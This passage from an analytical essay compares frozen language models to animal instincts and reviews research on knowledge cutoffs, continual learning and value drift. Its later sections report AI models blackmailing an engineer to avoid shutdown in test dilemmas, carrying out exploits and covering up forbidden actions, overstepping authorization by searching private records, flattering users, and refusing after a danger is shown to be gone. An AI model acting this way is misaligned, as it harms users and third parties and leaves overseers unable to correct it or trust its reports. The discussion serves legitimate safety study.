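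This protection probably has limits. The agent still uses the faulty goal to evaluate its situation at every step, so learning keeps pushing its behaviour in the wrong direction. This does little harm if the agent dies before its behaviour has changed much. An agent that lived much longer, or learned much faster, could unlearn the good behaviour it was born with. A new environment would also expose the fault, because the agent would have to learn again and the faulty goal would lead it to learn the wrong behaviour.

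The evidence for goal drift is thin. Mitchell and Forrest note that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo add that Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests, published no code and left out important settings such as the learning rates. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo therefore built their own version of the simulation and ran it 4,000 times for each type of agent, stopping every run after 2,000 steps.

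Their results partly agree with the original. Populations whose neural networks both evolved and learned lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone and 837 for evolution alone. But populations that only evolved did slightly worse than agents that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules helped populations that only learned more than adding evolution did, raising their average to 1,149 steps.

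These runs were much too short to show whether goals drift; Ackley and Littman reported the Baldwin effect and shielding in runs of more than 3 million steps. Their simulation makes it plausible that a population can keep a good habit while losing the goal behind it, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in other systems.

### Successive AI models

AI developers can pass what one model learns in use directly to the next, which natural selection cannot do. Suppose thousands of copies of a coding assistant learn during a year of use that a new command has replaced an old one. The developers can train the next model on records of these sessions, so that it knows the new command from its first day. This is closer to Lamarck's theory, in which offspring inherit acquired traits, than to Baldwin's.

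Hinton and Nowlan argued that Lamarckian inheritance would be very difficult even if experience could alter genes, because it would require working backwards from a learned behaviour, through the complications of development, to the genes that would produce it. Turney met this problem when he evolved settings for a program that learned to classify cases. He knew of no way to calculate from a finished classifier which settings would have produced it.

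Neural networks largely avoid the problem. Developers can copy a model's changed weights directly. They can also start a new model and use training to adjust its weights until its answers resemble the examples they give it. But the new model may match its predecessor on those examples and still differ from it elsewhere.

This shortcut is much faster than the Baldwin effect and has weaker safeguards. In Fontanari and Santos's model, a behaviour became innate after about 2,000 generations in which animals that performed it well had more offspring. Developers can build a learned habit into the next release whether or not the habit is good. If CodeBot has learned to give way to users who push back, a new model trained on its conversations may give way from the start. But developers can read the conversations before training and remove any bad examples they recognise, which natural selection cannot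 do.

Developers could also use a process closer to Baldwin's, in which they let several candidate models learn in use for a while, choose the one that did best, and build the next generation from its original weights, without anything it had learned. Keesing and Stork's result would then be a reason not to test the candidates only after long adaptation, when a poor starting model with good notes may look as capable as a better one. Testing each candidate before it adapts, and again after different amounts of experience, would show more of the difference.

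Developers may also have little reason to build in what a model can easily learn, just as selection hardly acted on the last few switches. Leaving it out is sensible for a software command, which may change again next year, but riskier for a safety rule. If the system follows the rule only because it rereads it from a file at the start of each session, it will stop following the rule if that file is lost.

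Ackley and Littman's simulation suggests a problem with testing a model's values. If a model has a trained habit of answering honestly in every situation its testers try, the tests may not show whether it would learn to be honest in situations the habit doesn't cover. A model that keeps learning will meet such situations, and what it treats as success will then influence which new habits it forms.

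The comparison is loose in two respects. The simulated agents kept goals and behaviour in separate networks, while developers have not built language models with such a clear division. Also, the agents' goals drifted because random mutation altered them in every generation. Copying an AI model does not mutate its weights, so its goals could change only for some other reason, such as further training on a different task. Developers can look for such changes by putting a copy of the model in an unfamiliar situation, letting it learn there, and examining what it has learned to do.

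## What in an AI system corresponds to instinct

A frozen model's behaviour looks like instinct if training does for the model what evolution does for an animal. But training also resembles what an animal learns during its life, and a model that has stopped learning resembles a young bird whose learned song has become fixed. The two comparisons lead to different expectations about which dispositions will go out of date and what would happen if the model started learning again.

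### Training as evolution

Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would improve the model's answers, then nudges all the weights accordingly. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares this process to evolution, and in-context learning to human learning. On this view, a model's frozen weights correspond to instincts, and each conversation corresponds to a lifetime. Training a language model takes far more text than a person ever sees, but a trained model, like a person, can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples. Gradient descent also resembles evolution mathematically, since under certain assumptions the average change in an evolving trait follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which fitness rises fastest.

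In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) reaches the related conclusion that animals start life with much of their behaviour already encoded in the genome. He reasons from how little practice young animals need. One system for answering questions about pictures learned from more than 10 million labelled examples, and a child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get that many answers. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species, for instance, still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

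Zador treats evolution as a slow kind of learning, in which the number of offspring serves as the reward. Animals therefore have two nested processes, evolution across generations and learning within each life, while a neural network's training has to accomplish what both do. He suggests that "supervised learning" is only partly accurate as a name for this training, and that "supervised evolution" would be about equally accurate. This supports only part of Buckman's comparison, because it implies that frozen weights contain counterparts of both instincts and what an animal learns during its life.

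The two processes also pass on very different amounts of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore encode rules for wiring a brain, a constraint that Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, would not need such rules, because its wiring list would fit into about 7 kilobytes.

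AI developers can copy every weight in a model. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than 1,000 times the capacity of the human genome. Buckman concedes that this is a weakness in his comparison, and that a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn baby.

Zador thinks the genomic bottleneck favours passing on general rules for wiring and learning that work in many situations. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024) uses artificial networks to study how a fairly simple genome could produce a complex circuit. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly says that evolution provides a method for finding knowledge, whereas training on text provides the knowledge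 itself.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy raised another objection in an October 2025 interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. He said developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because models learn by imitating what people have put on the internet. A model may therefore act friendly because it has imitated friendly people, not because friendliness helped its predecessors survive.

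### Evolved tastes as a warning about trained goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use evolution as a warning about the goals AI may end up with. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to, and it doesn't need to know that winter is coming or want descendants. Selection acted on what squirrels did, and an urge to hide nuts was much easier to evolve than the ability to plan for winter.

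Human tastes have a similar origin. Our ancestors evolved a liking for sweetness because a concept of nutrition would have been much harder to build into the brain. The liking was a good proxy for nutrition as long as sweet food was usually nourishing. It became harmful when people learned to make food that was sweeter than anything their ancestors ate.

Training also selects for behaviour regardless of what produces it. If users give high ratings to answers they like, a model could earn those ratings by helping people or by pleasing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think recent models acquired something like an urge to flatter, which becomes dangerous when a user is close to psychosis. They expect a more capable AI to find new ways of satisfying urges like this one, much as humans invented junk food, and to rely less and less on doing what its developers intended.

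Flattery is good evidence that training can produce a proxy, but a model that flatters people is very different from one that kills them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares support their larger claim with an analogy instead of evidence, and offer no theory that data could refute. The flattery example partly answers this objection, but it comes from observing AI models, so the squirrel analogy adds little to it.

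In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss where their comparison fails. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so natural selection sometimes produced people who simply care about honesty. A model can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so training could make it sound honest without making it care about honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes AI more worrying. But the same capacity allows developers to teach a model in far more detail than natural selection could, including what to do when honesty has drawbacks. The size of the network doesn't determine whether the model learns to be honest or only to sound honest.

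### Training as a lifetime

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, compares training to learning within one life. In his theory, as described in the magazine Asterisk, the brain has two main parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, produces little of use at first, like a network with random weights, and changes throughout life. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It controls innate reactions and sends rewards and other signals that direct learning. Humans and squirrels have similar learning machinery, but different signals lead humans to learn social skills and squirrels to bury nuts.

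Songbirds provide some of the best evidence for signals of this kind. While a young bird practises, some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note has come closer to the tutor's song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so its song stays as it is.

A scientist may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of an admired colleague, even though the hardwired steering part has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that some circuits in the learning part learn to predict how the steering part will react, which connects new concepts to old feelings. A baby laughs at peekaboo because it senses a little danger while basically safe, and an adult laughs at much more abstract versions of this. If Byrnes is right, what a person finds shameful or funny can change greatly while the underlying signals stay the same. But researchers have not yet confirmed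 the details of his theory.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes applies this view to AI. Programmers take the place of evolution, and the code they write corresponds to the genome. Lifetime learning corresponds to training, and an adult's way of thinking corresponds to the trained model. The innate part of an AI system is then its architecture (how its units are arranged), its learning rule and its reward signal.

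Byrnes expects engineers to keep designing learning methods themselves. Automated search works well for programs that are complicated but take little computation to run, such as one that recognises trucks in pictures. Learning methods rest on a few simple principles, but running one may take a supercomputer weeks, so searching through many of them takes a lot of computation. His argument is mainly about future AI that resembles the brain, and *Asterisk* points out that developers don't train language models in the way he describes.

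A person's steering part keeps working for life, while a frozen model's reward signal stops when training ends. The model keeps the habits the signal produced, but nothing continues to reinforce or correct them.

### Pope's objections to reasoning from evolution

Some writers on AI safety predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that kept it well behaved stop working. They often cite the rapid rise of human civilisation after a long period of slow evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that this rise had a specific cause that AI development lacks.

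Evolution makes one small change per generation. A single brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in that time, on Pope's estimate of two per second for 20 years. In most animals, everything learned through those updates is lost at death. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. AI developers don't discard a billion learning steps for every change they make, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

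Pope also rejects the lesson about tastes. Because each generation learns afresh, he regards ancestral and modern people as separate training runs on different data, rather than as the same people trained in one environment and moved to another. A person who likes ice cream has eaten it, and the brain's reward circuits responded as they were built to. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not have learned to value it, whereas AI systems encounter human values during training.

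Much of this disagreement is about what counts as training. Yudkowsky and Soares include the evolution of the reward circuits, while Pope includes only the person's own experience. The difference matters when comparing frozen models with those that keep learning. Someone who develops a taste for ice cream resembles a continually learning model with a flawed reward signal, since each experience strengthens the unwanted habit. A frozen model can apply an old proxy to a new situation, like the goose that retrieves the wrong object, but doing so doesn't reinforce the proxy.

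*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope goes too far, because even if we can fully explain one development in human history, the rest of evolution may still be useful evidence about AI. This seems right. Pope gives good reasons not to expect AI to repeat the pace of human history, but they don't refute the more general point that selecting for behaviour can produce an unintended goal. He also puts little faith in his own preferred comparison, saying only that human learning tells us more about AI than evolution does.

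### Training as a sensitive period that has closed

A frozen model also resembles an adult zebra finch, whose sensitive period for learning song is over. Writers on AI more often compare it to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories. Yudkowsky and Soares say that language models of 2024 resembled such people because they remembered events from before training ended but not yesterday's conversation. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the same comparison.

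Amnesia describes what happens to facts well, but dispositions are more like behavior learned in a sensitive period that has since closed. An adult finch still has its memory, but its song no longer changes. A model's tendency to refuse certain requests could be fixed in the same way. It may fit the conditions under which developers trained the model and stay the same long after those conditions have gone.

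Training differs from a sensitive period in how it ends. In animals, sensitive periods close through changes in the brain and body, and selection has shaped their timing. Even thyroid hormone cannot keep a chick's imprinting period open for long. Developers choose when to stop training a model, and they may do so because of cost or a release date. Stopping does not make the weights harder to change, so anyone who controls them can resume training at any time.

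### How a frozen model can respond flexibly

A reflex links a particular stimulus to a particular response. In a language model, the weights define a calculation, and its result depends on the whole input:

output = f(input, weights).

Suppose a unit multiplies its input signal by a weight of 2, so a signal of 3 gives 6. If an earlier sentence in the conversation raises the signal to 4, the result is 8, the same as if the signal had stayed at 3 and the weight had risen to about 2.67. So context can have the same effect as a temporary change in the weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) studies how models pick up new patterns from their input in this way.

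A language model also adds to its own input. It writes one word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written influences what comes next. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Llama 3.1 405B performs at most about 500 operations in sequence for each word or part of a word, because it has 126 layers with about four operations each. The model can carry out much longer chains of reasoning by writing down intermediate results. The small networks that learned which slot machine arm to pull also had fixed weights, so such flexibility doesn't require a large model.

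Training therefore fixes how a model responds to different inputs, and those responses can follow general tendencies. For example, an assistant that has just learned a new software library from its manual can refuse to use it to write malware, even though the library did not exist when training ended.

Such a tendency may be crude or sensible. For example, a model might refuse to discuss a software flaw that no longer affects any machine. If it refuses whenever the flaw is named, it will keep refusing even after users show that the danger is over. A model that refuses only when an answer seems likely to help an attacker may answer. Both models are frozen, but only the first, which reacts to the name, behaves like a stickleback attacking anything with a red belly.

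The extent of this flexibility is disputed. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read as input. He predicts that it could not solve difficult new problems or develop the subject further. The ideas in the textbooks depend on one another, and the model has to make sense of them all again, with the same weights, for every word it writes. A human student's brain changes over weeks of study, so a sentence that was once meaningless becomes easy to understand.

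One reply to Byrnes is that the model could write explanations suited to itself and use them to understand the next idea faster. The results it stores while processing earlier text could then serve much the same purpose as changed weights. Training on long tasks might also teach it to write and use such explanations well. Byrnes answers that these explanations are just another textbook. He knew of no one who had run the experiment to test his prediction.

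Whether a frozen model can build new concepts from text matters most for a system that has to run for a very long time. If it can, it could keep up with large changes in science and society. If it can only recombine concepts from its training, no archive of notes will let it keep up once the world differs too much from the one it learned about.

### What the comparisons predict

The table compares a frozen language model with its three possible counterparts in animals.

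| | Frozen language model | Evolved instinct | Lifetime learning | Closed sensitive period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is stored** | Weights | Genetic rules for building a brain | Changes in one brain | A trait set early in life |
| **How much information** | Hundreds of gigabytes in a large model | Under 1 gigabyte in humans | Changes spread over some 100 trillion connections in humans | Depends on the trait |
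| **What selects it** | Developers' choice of data, rewards and tests | Survival and reproduction | Experience and innate rewards | Early experience and innate biases |
| **Handling of new cases** | Reasons from its input, within disputed limits | Follows inherited responses | Builds new learning on old | Can adapt in other ways |
| **Who can revise it** | Anyone who controls the weights | No one, except through breeding or gene editing | The animal, through experience | Often no one, or only with difficulty |

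A model's weights are most like lifetime learning in what they store, because training adjusts the connections themselves. But every copy of a model starts with the same weights, much as members of a species start with the same instincts. The biggest difference from both is that developers can examine a model's dispositions and deliberately change them.

If frozen weights are like instincts, we should expect mismatch where a model uses a simple cue that is no longer reliable. In-context learning may correct the error if the model detects the new evidence and its training lets it respond. If training is more like a lifetime, the model resembles an adult who stopped learning, with outdated knowledge but perhaps sound values. Whether those values were sound to begin with depends on the reward signal. The analogy with a closed sensitive period suggests that values can also become outdated if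 they were closely fitted to conditions at the time of training.

The predictions about value drift differ more. Treating weights as instincts suggests keeping new learning in the model's input or notes, so that its basic dispositions don't change. *Learning, Fast and Slow* gives some support for this. Its method adapted a model partly through text and partly through its weights, which caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning on the weights alone. It also kept the model's outputs closer to the original's, with up to 70% less change on a standard measure. But a small overall change could still include a change in values.

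If training is like a lifetime, continual learning need not cause drift. A person can learn for decades while the steering part of the brain keeps sending much the same signals, and a model might also keep learning this way under a good and stable reward. Pope is fairly optimistic about the direct effects of further training, because teaching a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. He is more worried about models that repeatedly produce or select their own training data, because the feedback could shift them away from human values in less predictable ways.

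Comparing training to a sensitive period gives less reason for confidence. Reopening the period could let the model replace an outdated disposition or a good one, depending on what it encounters next. In a 2026 talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan warns that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single unchanging model. Those methods would have to track the model as it changes.

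The source of a continually learning model's rewards is therefore important. Animals' steering signals are internal and roughly the same across a species. A deployed model may get its rewards from users, automated tests or the company that runs it. Over centuries, all of these could change or disappear, even if the learning method stayed the same.

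## Tests of frozen models in changed conditions

If frozen weights work like instincts, a model should fail where the world has changed since its training and nothing in its input reveals the change. Such failures are easiest to look for in factual knowledge, because researchers can date facts. Skills and dispositions are much harder to date, so most of the evidence about them comes from putting models in unfamiliar situations.

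### Facts after the cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models know financial events from before and after their cutoffs. It has 200 questions about Chinese and American markets for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, 9,000 in all. Each question concerns something that first became public that month and was hard to infer beforehand, such as a central bank's interest rate decision. The model must pick one of four answers without any documents or search results.

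A model that knows 60% of a month's answers and guesses the rest will score about 70%, and one that knows none will score about 25%. Li and colleagues looked for a fall in scores from a high level to a low one, and estimated the months in which it started and ended. These months varied between models, and the estimates were more precise for some models than for others. Two models, Sol and Luna, were significantly worse at recalling company earnings from after the fall. The effect on practical tasks, such as ranking assets by likely returns, varied between markets.

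*LLMLagBench* (2025) found that one model can have several partial knowledge cutoffs, because it picks up knowledge differently in different phases of training. The cutoff date a developer announces can also differ from the measured one by months or years.

Old text can also outweigh new text in the training data. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, describes an earlier test of eight language models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed. The models often gave the old answer because older literature dominated their training data. A later cutoff may therefore do little to help a model answer correctly about a fact that changed recently. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on historical Polish texts, cites a 2022 study in which further training on newer text recovered only part of the lost performance across eight tasks.

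A search engine could in principle supply every fact in Li and colleagues' questions, but none of these tests measured how much of the loss a search tool recovers. That depends partly on whether the model recognizes when to search. *LLMLagBench* found that smaller models were less likely to decline questions about events after their cutoff, which makes them more likely to invent an answer. A model that is confident about an outdated fact has little reason to look it up. Similarly, the agents that reread their own past attempts in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment often skipped checking the current task.

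### Do skills go out of date?

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on puzzles people had written and posted online over many years. Every model did worse on puzzles posted after the cutoff than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 66.7% to 60.7%, and Grok 4.7 from 56.5% to 32.0%.

Solving puzzles takes much the same reasoning as it did in 2020, so outdated skills are unlikely to explain the drops. *Puzzling-Bench* suggests that weaker models' training data may have included the older puzzles, or that recent puzzles may be harder in ways that affect weaker models more. Only 56 puzzles came from after the cutoff, so each difference has a standard error of about 8 points, and only the three largest drops exceed twice that. Among puzzles from before the cutoff, scores did not fall steadily as the puzzles became more recent. Opus 5.5 still solved most of the puzzles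 posted after the cutoff, so at least some frozen skills carry over well to new cases.

A model's skill can still go out of date when the task changes, for example when a software library removes an old command. Its developers then have to decide what kind of update it needs.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight ways of updating a model. Besides the sequence of unrelated subjects and the changed Wikipedia facts, the researchers tested these methods on financial data that drifts slowly and on tasks where the model's earlier actions change the situation. Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

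| What the update changes | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | GEPA | Rewrites the instructions repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best |
| Instructions | ACE | Adds, keeps or drops entries in a written playbook |
| Weights, using examples | SFT | Trains the model on correct answers |
| Weights, using examples | SDFT | Trains on examples while pulling the model towards its own earlier answers |
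| Weights, using rewards | GRPO | Strengthens answers that score above the average of their group |
| Weights, using rewards | SDPO | Trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones |
| A small add-on | Cartridges | Leaves the main model frozen and trains a new component for each stage |
| Weights, temporarily | In-place TTT | Adjusts some weights for one input, then resets them |

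In the sequence of unrelated subjects, GEPA soon lost its gain in finance, while SDFT maintained its performance throughout.

The main test of changed facts used Wikipedia edits, many of which only reformat a name or reorder a list, so the model was often training on facts that had not changed. In that test, GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. When the researchers repeated the test with only real changes and gave partial credit for partly correct answers, SDFT's score on unchanged facts stayed level, but SDFT and most of the other methods did not learn the changed facts. The two reward-based methods reached about 0.22 on the last month's changes, compared with 0.17 before training.

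That is a small gain from a single training run, and the test's design may explain it. For each period, the researchers list 500 changed facts for training and 50 for evaluation. If the two sets don't overlap, a model could hardly do well, because learning that a city has a new mayor doesn't help it name a football team's new coach. GEPA may have avoided this problem in the main test because its search kept the instructions that scored best on a validation set containing changed facts. So the training run is weak evidence that changing the weights is a poor way to update facts.

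In the test of slow drift, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A single report is a very weak guide to this. After the later stages of training, the model trained with SDFT predicted about 62% of future cases correctly, compared with roughly 50% for the untrained model. Results on future years got worse with GEPA, ACE and GRPO. GEPA added general advice on financial analysis to the instructions, which did not help. GRPO strengthens whatever earned a reward, and a bad judgment about share prices often earns one by luck.

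SDFT's lead may be partly due to chance, because each year had only 50 test reports, which gives a standard error of about 7 points. The "future" years had also already passed when Qwen3-8B was originally trained, well after 2020. Li and colleagues designed their questions to expose this problem, in which a model seems to predict an event that it may remember.

Written instructions were much more useful in the last kind of change. In one chain of tasks, an agent must create an email label, rename it and then apply the renamed label to a message, so a mistake at one step spoils the next. A playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the 8B model on a stronger model's successful attempts raised its success on these chains from zero to 40%. Almost nothing worked on ten-step chains. The researchers tested the playbook and the training on different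 models, so these figures can't show which works better.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that instructions alone are insufficient for most kinds of change, which is too strong a claim for a comparison that relied mainly on one small model and left out search. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents, by contrast, got most of their improvement from text. A more modest reading is that text works well when the model can already do the task but needs to be told about local practices. Changing the weights is more useful when the lesson is a faint pattern spread over thousands of cases and nobody can state it in a sentence.

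### Should deployed systems keep learning?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many reinforcement learning systems should never stop changing their weights. Developers usually train these systems, freeze them, and retrain them when performance has dropped too far. Behdin and colleagues think this wastes information whenever a reward signal is still available in use and the world is too complex for the system to have found the best behaviour in training. They accept that a program that has solved checkers can stop learning, because nothing it could learn would improve its play.

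They give four reasons why a system's situation changes after release:

- The system's own actions change it. When Lyft's software sends a driver across a city, it alters which drivers are available for the next passengers.
- The surroundings change for other reasons, such as the seasons, new regulations or wear in a machine.
- The goals change, because the people responsible for the system revise their priorities or add safety rules.
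- Situations arise that training never included. Some are rare and disastrous, and the system may treat them as impossible.

Their experiment concerns the second reason. A motor has to swing a hanging rod upright and keep it there while rust builds up in the joint. Friction slows the rod by an amount proportional to b × ω, where ω is the speed of rotation and b measures the rust. If b doubles, the motor needs twice as much force to cancel the friction at the same speed.

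The researchers let one controller keep learning for 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, they copied it and ran the copy without further learning. When the joint was clean, the later copies performed as well as the original. When the joint was rusting, the copies got worse as the friction rose, while the original stayed close to its best performance. The same thing happened across 30 runs.

The experiment clearly shows a frozen skill going out of date, but its conditions favour learning because the reward is always accurate and the goal never changes. The frozen copies also received only the rod's position and speed, with no record of how it had responded to earlier pushes. A frozen controller with such a record might estimate how stiff the joint had become and push harder, much as Lange and Sprekeler's networks adapted within a lifetime without changing their weights. Behdin and colleagues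 accept that such adaptation can count as continual learning, but they consider it an open question whether a limited memory is enough.

The case for freezing a model is that the system in use is the one people tested. Testers can examine it at length, catalogue how it fails and estimate how badly it can perform, and no change in the weights will suddenly make their findings obsolete. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed system isn't safe either, because it gets worse as the world changes or needs people to step in. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version that can take over if the learning system misbehaves.

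Behdin and colleagues' reply works well for rust but is much weaker for changing goals, where human intervention is a safeguard as well as an expense. A learner improves at whatever its reward measures, so it will follow a change in public values only if someone changes the reward. They limit their argument to systems whose reward signal people can trust.

Freezing guarantees only that the weights stay the same. Users may put the system in situations the testers never tried, and the tests can go out of date.

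### Good behaviour in unfamiliar situations

Anthropic's Claude 4 models are an example. In 2025, the company reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and found that nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless behaviour had consisted of conversations without tool use. This had been enough while people mostly used Claude for conversation, but not for an agent that could read a company's email and act on it.

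The researchers think that in such unfamiliar cases the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on a superficial cue, much as a stickleback's attack depends on seeing a red belly.

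The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI was tempted in much the same way and behaved well. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then wrote new responses to the same kind of dilemma, in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

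In another set of examples, a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, for example on whether to reach a reasonable goal by getting round some form of oversight. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour. These results depended on the quality of the answers. Claude had revised each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values Claude should have, and without that revision the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

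Training a model on cases like those in a test can also lead developers who rely only on that test to think they have solved a problem when they haven't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those cases.

Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, cutting one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the material was not about blackmail. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary harmful requests, and the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were useless for those requests.

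This is encouraging for a model that has to stay frozen for a long time, because developers can't list every situation it will meet, and a model that has learned reasons may apply them where no example fits. But Kutasov and colleagues tested a finite set of scenarios, mostly on small and mid-sized models, and they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. The "reasons" here are the explanations in the model's answers, so the experiments don't establish that the model acts on them.

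Misbehaviour has also occurred outside fictional tests. Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Anthropic, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These incidents are consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training carries over better than other training but did not find that any of it removes misbehaviour altogether. Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This makes it harder to tell whether a model that passes a test has a sound disposition or has only learned to handle that kind of case.

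### Overstepping with unchanged weights

A model can also misbehave in ordinary office work, without any threat to shut it down. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models 648 tasks that they could complete with the information and tools they were allowed to use. Each task also offered a tempting shortcut beyond those limits. In one example, an agent already has the contact details it needs to draft a follow-up email, but some agents also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

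Cao and colleagues call this "authorization drift", though the model's weights stay the same throughout the task and no attacker is involved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its tasks and overstepped its limits in 57% of them. The models that overstepped least were also the least capable. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 3% of runs but completed only 27% of the tasks.

The capable models usually did not need to overstep their limits. For 86% of the tasks in one analysis, at least one run succeeded while staying within them. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded as often when it stayed within the limits as it did overall. Each model's rate of overstepping varied by less than 2 percentage points between repeated rounds, so the behaviour was not due to chance. The most common fault was collecting too much data, which fits a general habit of gathering whatever might be useful, a habit that helps when everything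 within reach is permitted.

These rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to elicit shortcuts. Their automatic check accepted a task only if a shortcut occurred in at least two of eight trial runs, which used two of the same 13 models. One of those two, Qwen3.6-35B, later had the highest rate, 61%, which this selection may have inflated. A reviewer who checked 20 tasks by hand judged that only 70% had a workable permitted route.

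Adding a separate planning step cut Qwen3.6-35B's rate of overstepping from 61% to 8%, but it did not solve the problem. In runs where the agent stayed within its limits, its success rate fell from 94% to 23%, so it may have overstepped less often because it did less.

Further training can weaken a model's safety habits, but these agents overstepped without further training. Their developers had released them with a stronger disposition to help than to respect unstated limits, and they overstepped when they had more access than a task required. Freezing a model's weights preserves this kind of fault.

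### No test of a change of era

All these tests either vary the task or cover a short period. Li and colleagues' questions span less than four years, the annual reports span six, and the Wikipedia comparison spans less than three months. Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas and Cao and colleagues' office tasks are set in the present. None reproduces a change of era, in which institutions disappear, words change meaning, and people come to disagree with their ancestors about right and wrong.

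Some of the materials for such a test already exist, including language models whose training text ends many decades before the present. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes a collection of Polish text from before 1918 and language models trained on it from scratch. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and TypewriterLM, a larger model trained only on English from before 1913.

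A model that only continues text has no trained disposition to refuse requests or accept correction. But researchers could train one to follow the legitimate authorities of 1913, as its own sources describe them, and give it documents about the century that followed. They could then test whether it recognises a successor state, rejects a forged order from an abolished office, and applies an old principle sensibly to a technology it has never read about. The experiment would also help test Byrnes's prediction that a frozen model cannot build a large body of new concepts from text alone. These models are small by current standards, so a failure might reflect their limited ability more than the age of their training data. A success would be more informative, because it would show that a disposition formed in one era can still work in another.

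## Experiments on whether further training changes values

Training a finished model on new material can change its behaviour on topics the material never mentioned. Researchers have produced such changes many times, mostly with training data chosen to produce them. It is less clear whether ordinary use would cause similar changes in a model that keeps learning, and whether the changes affect the model's values or only its habit of refusing requests.

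### Three predictions

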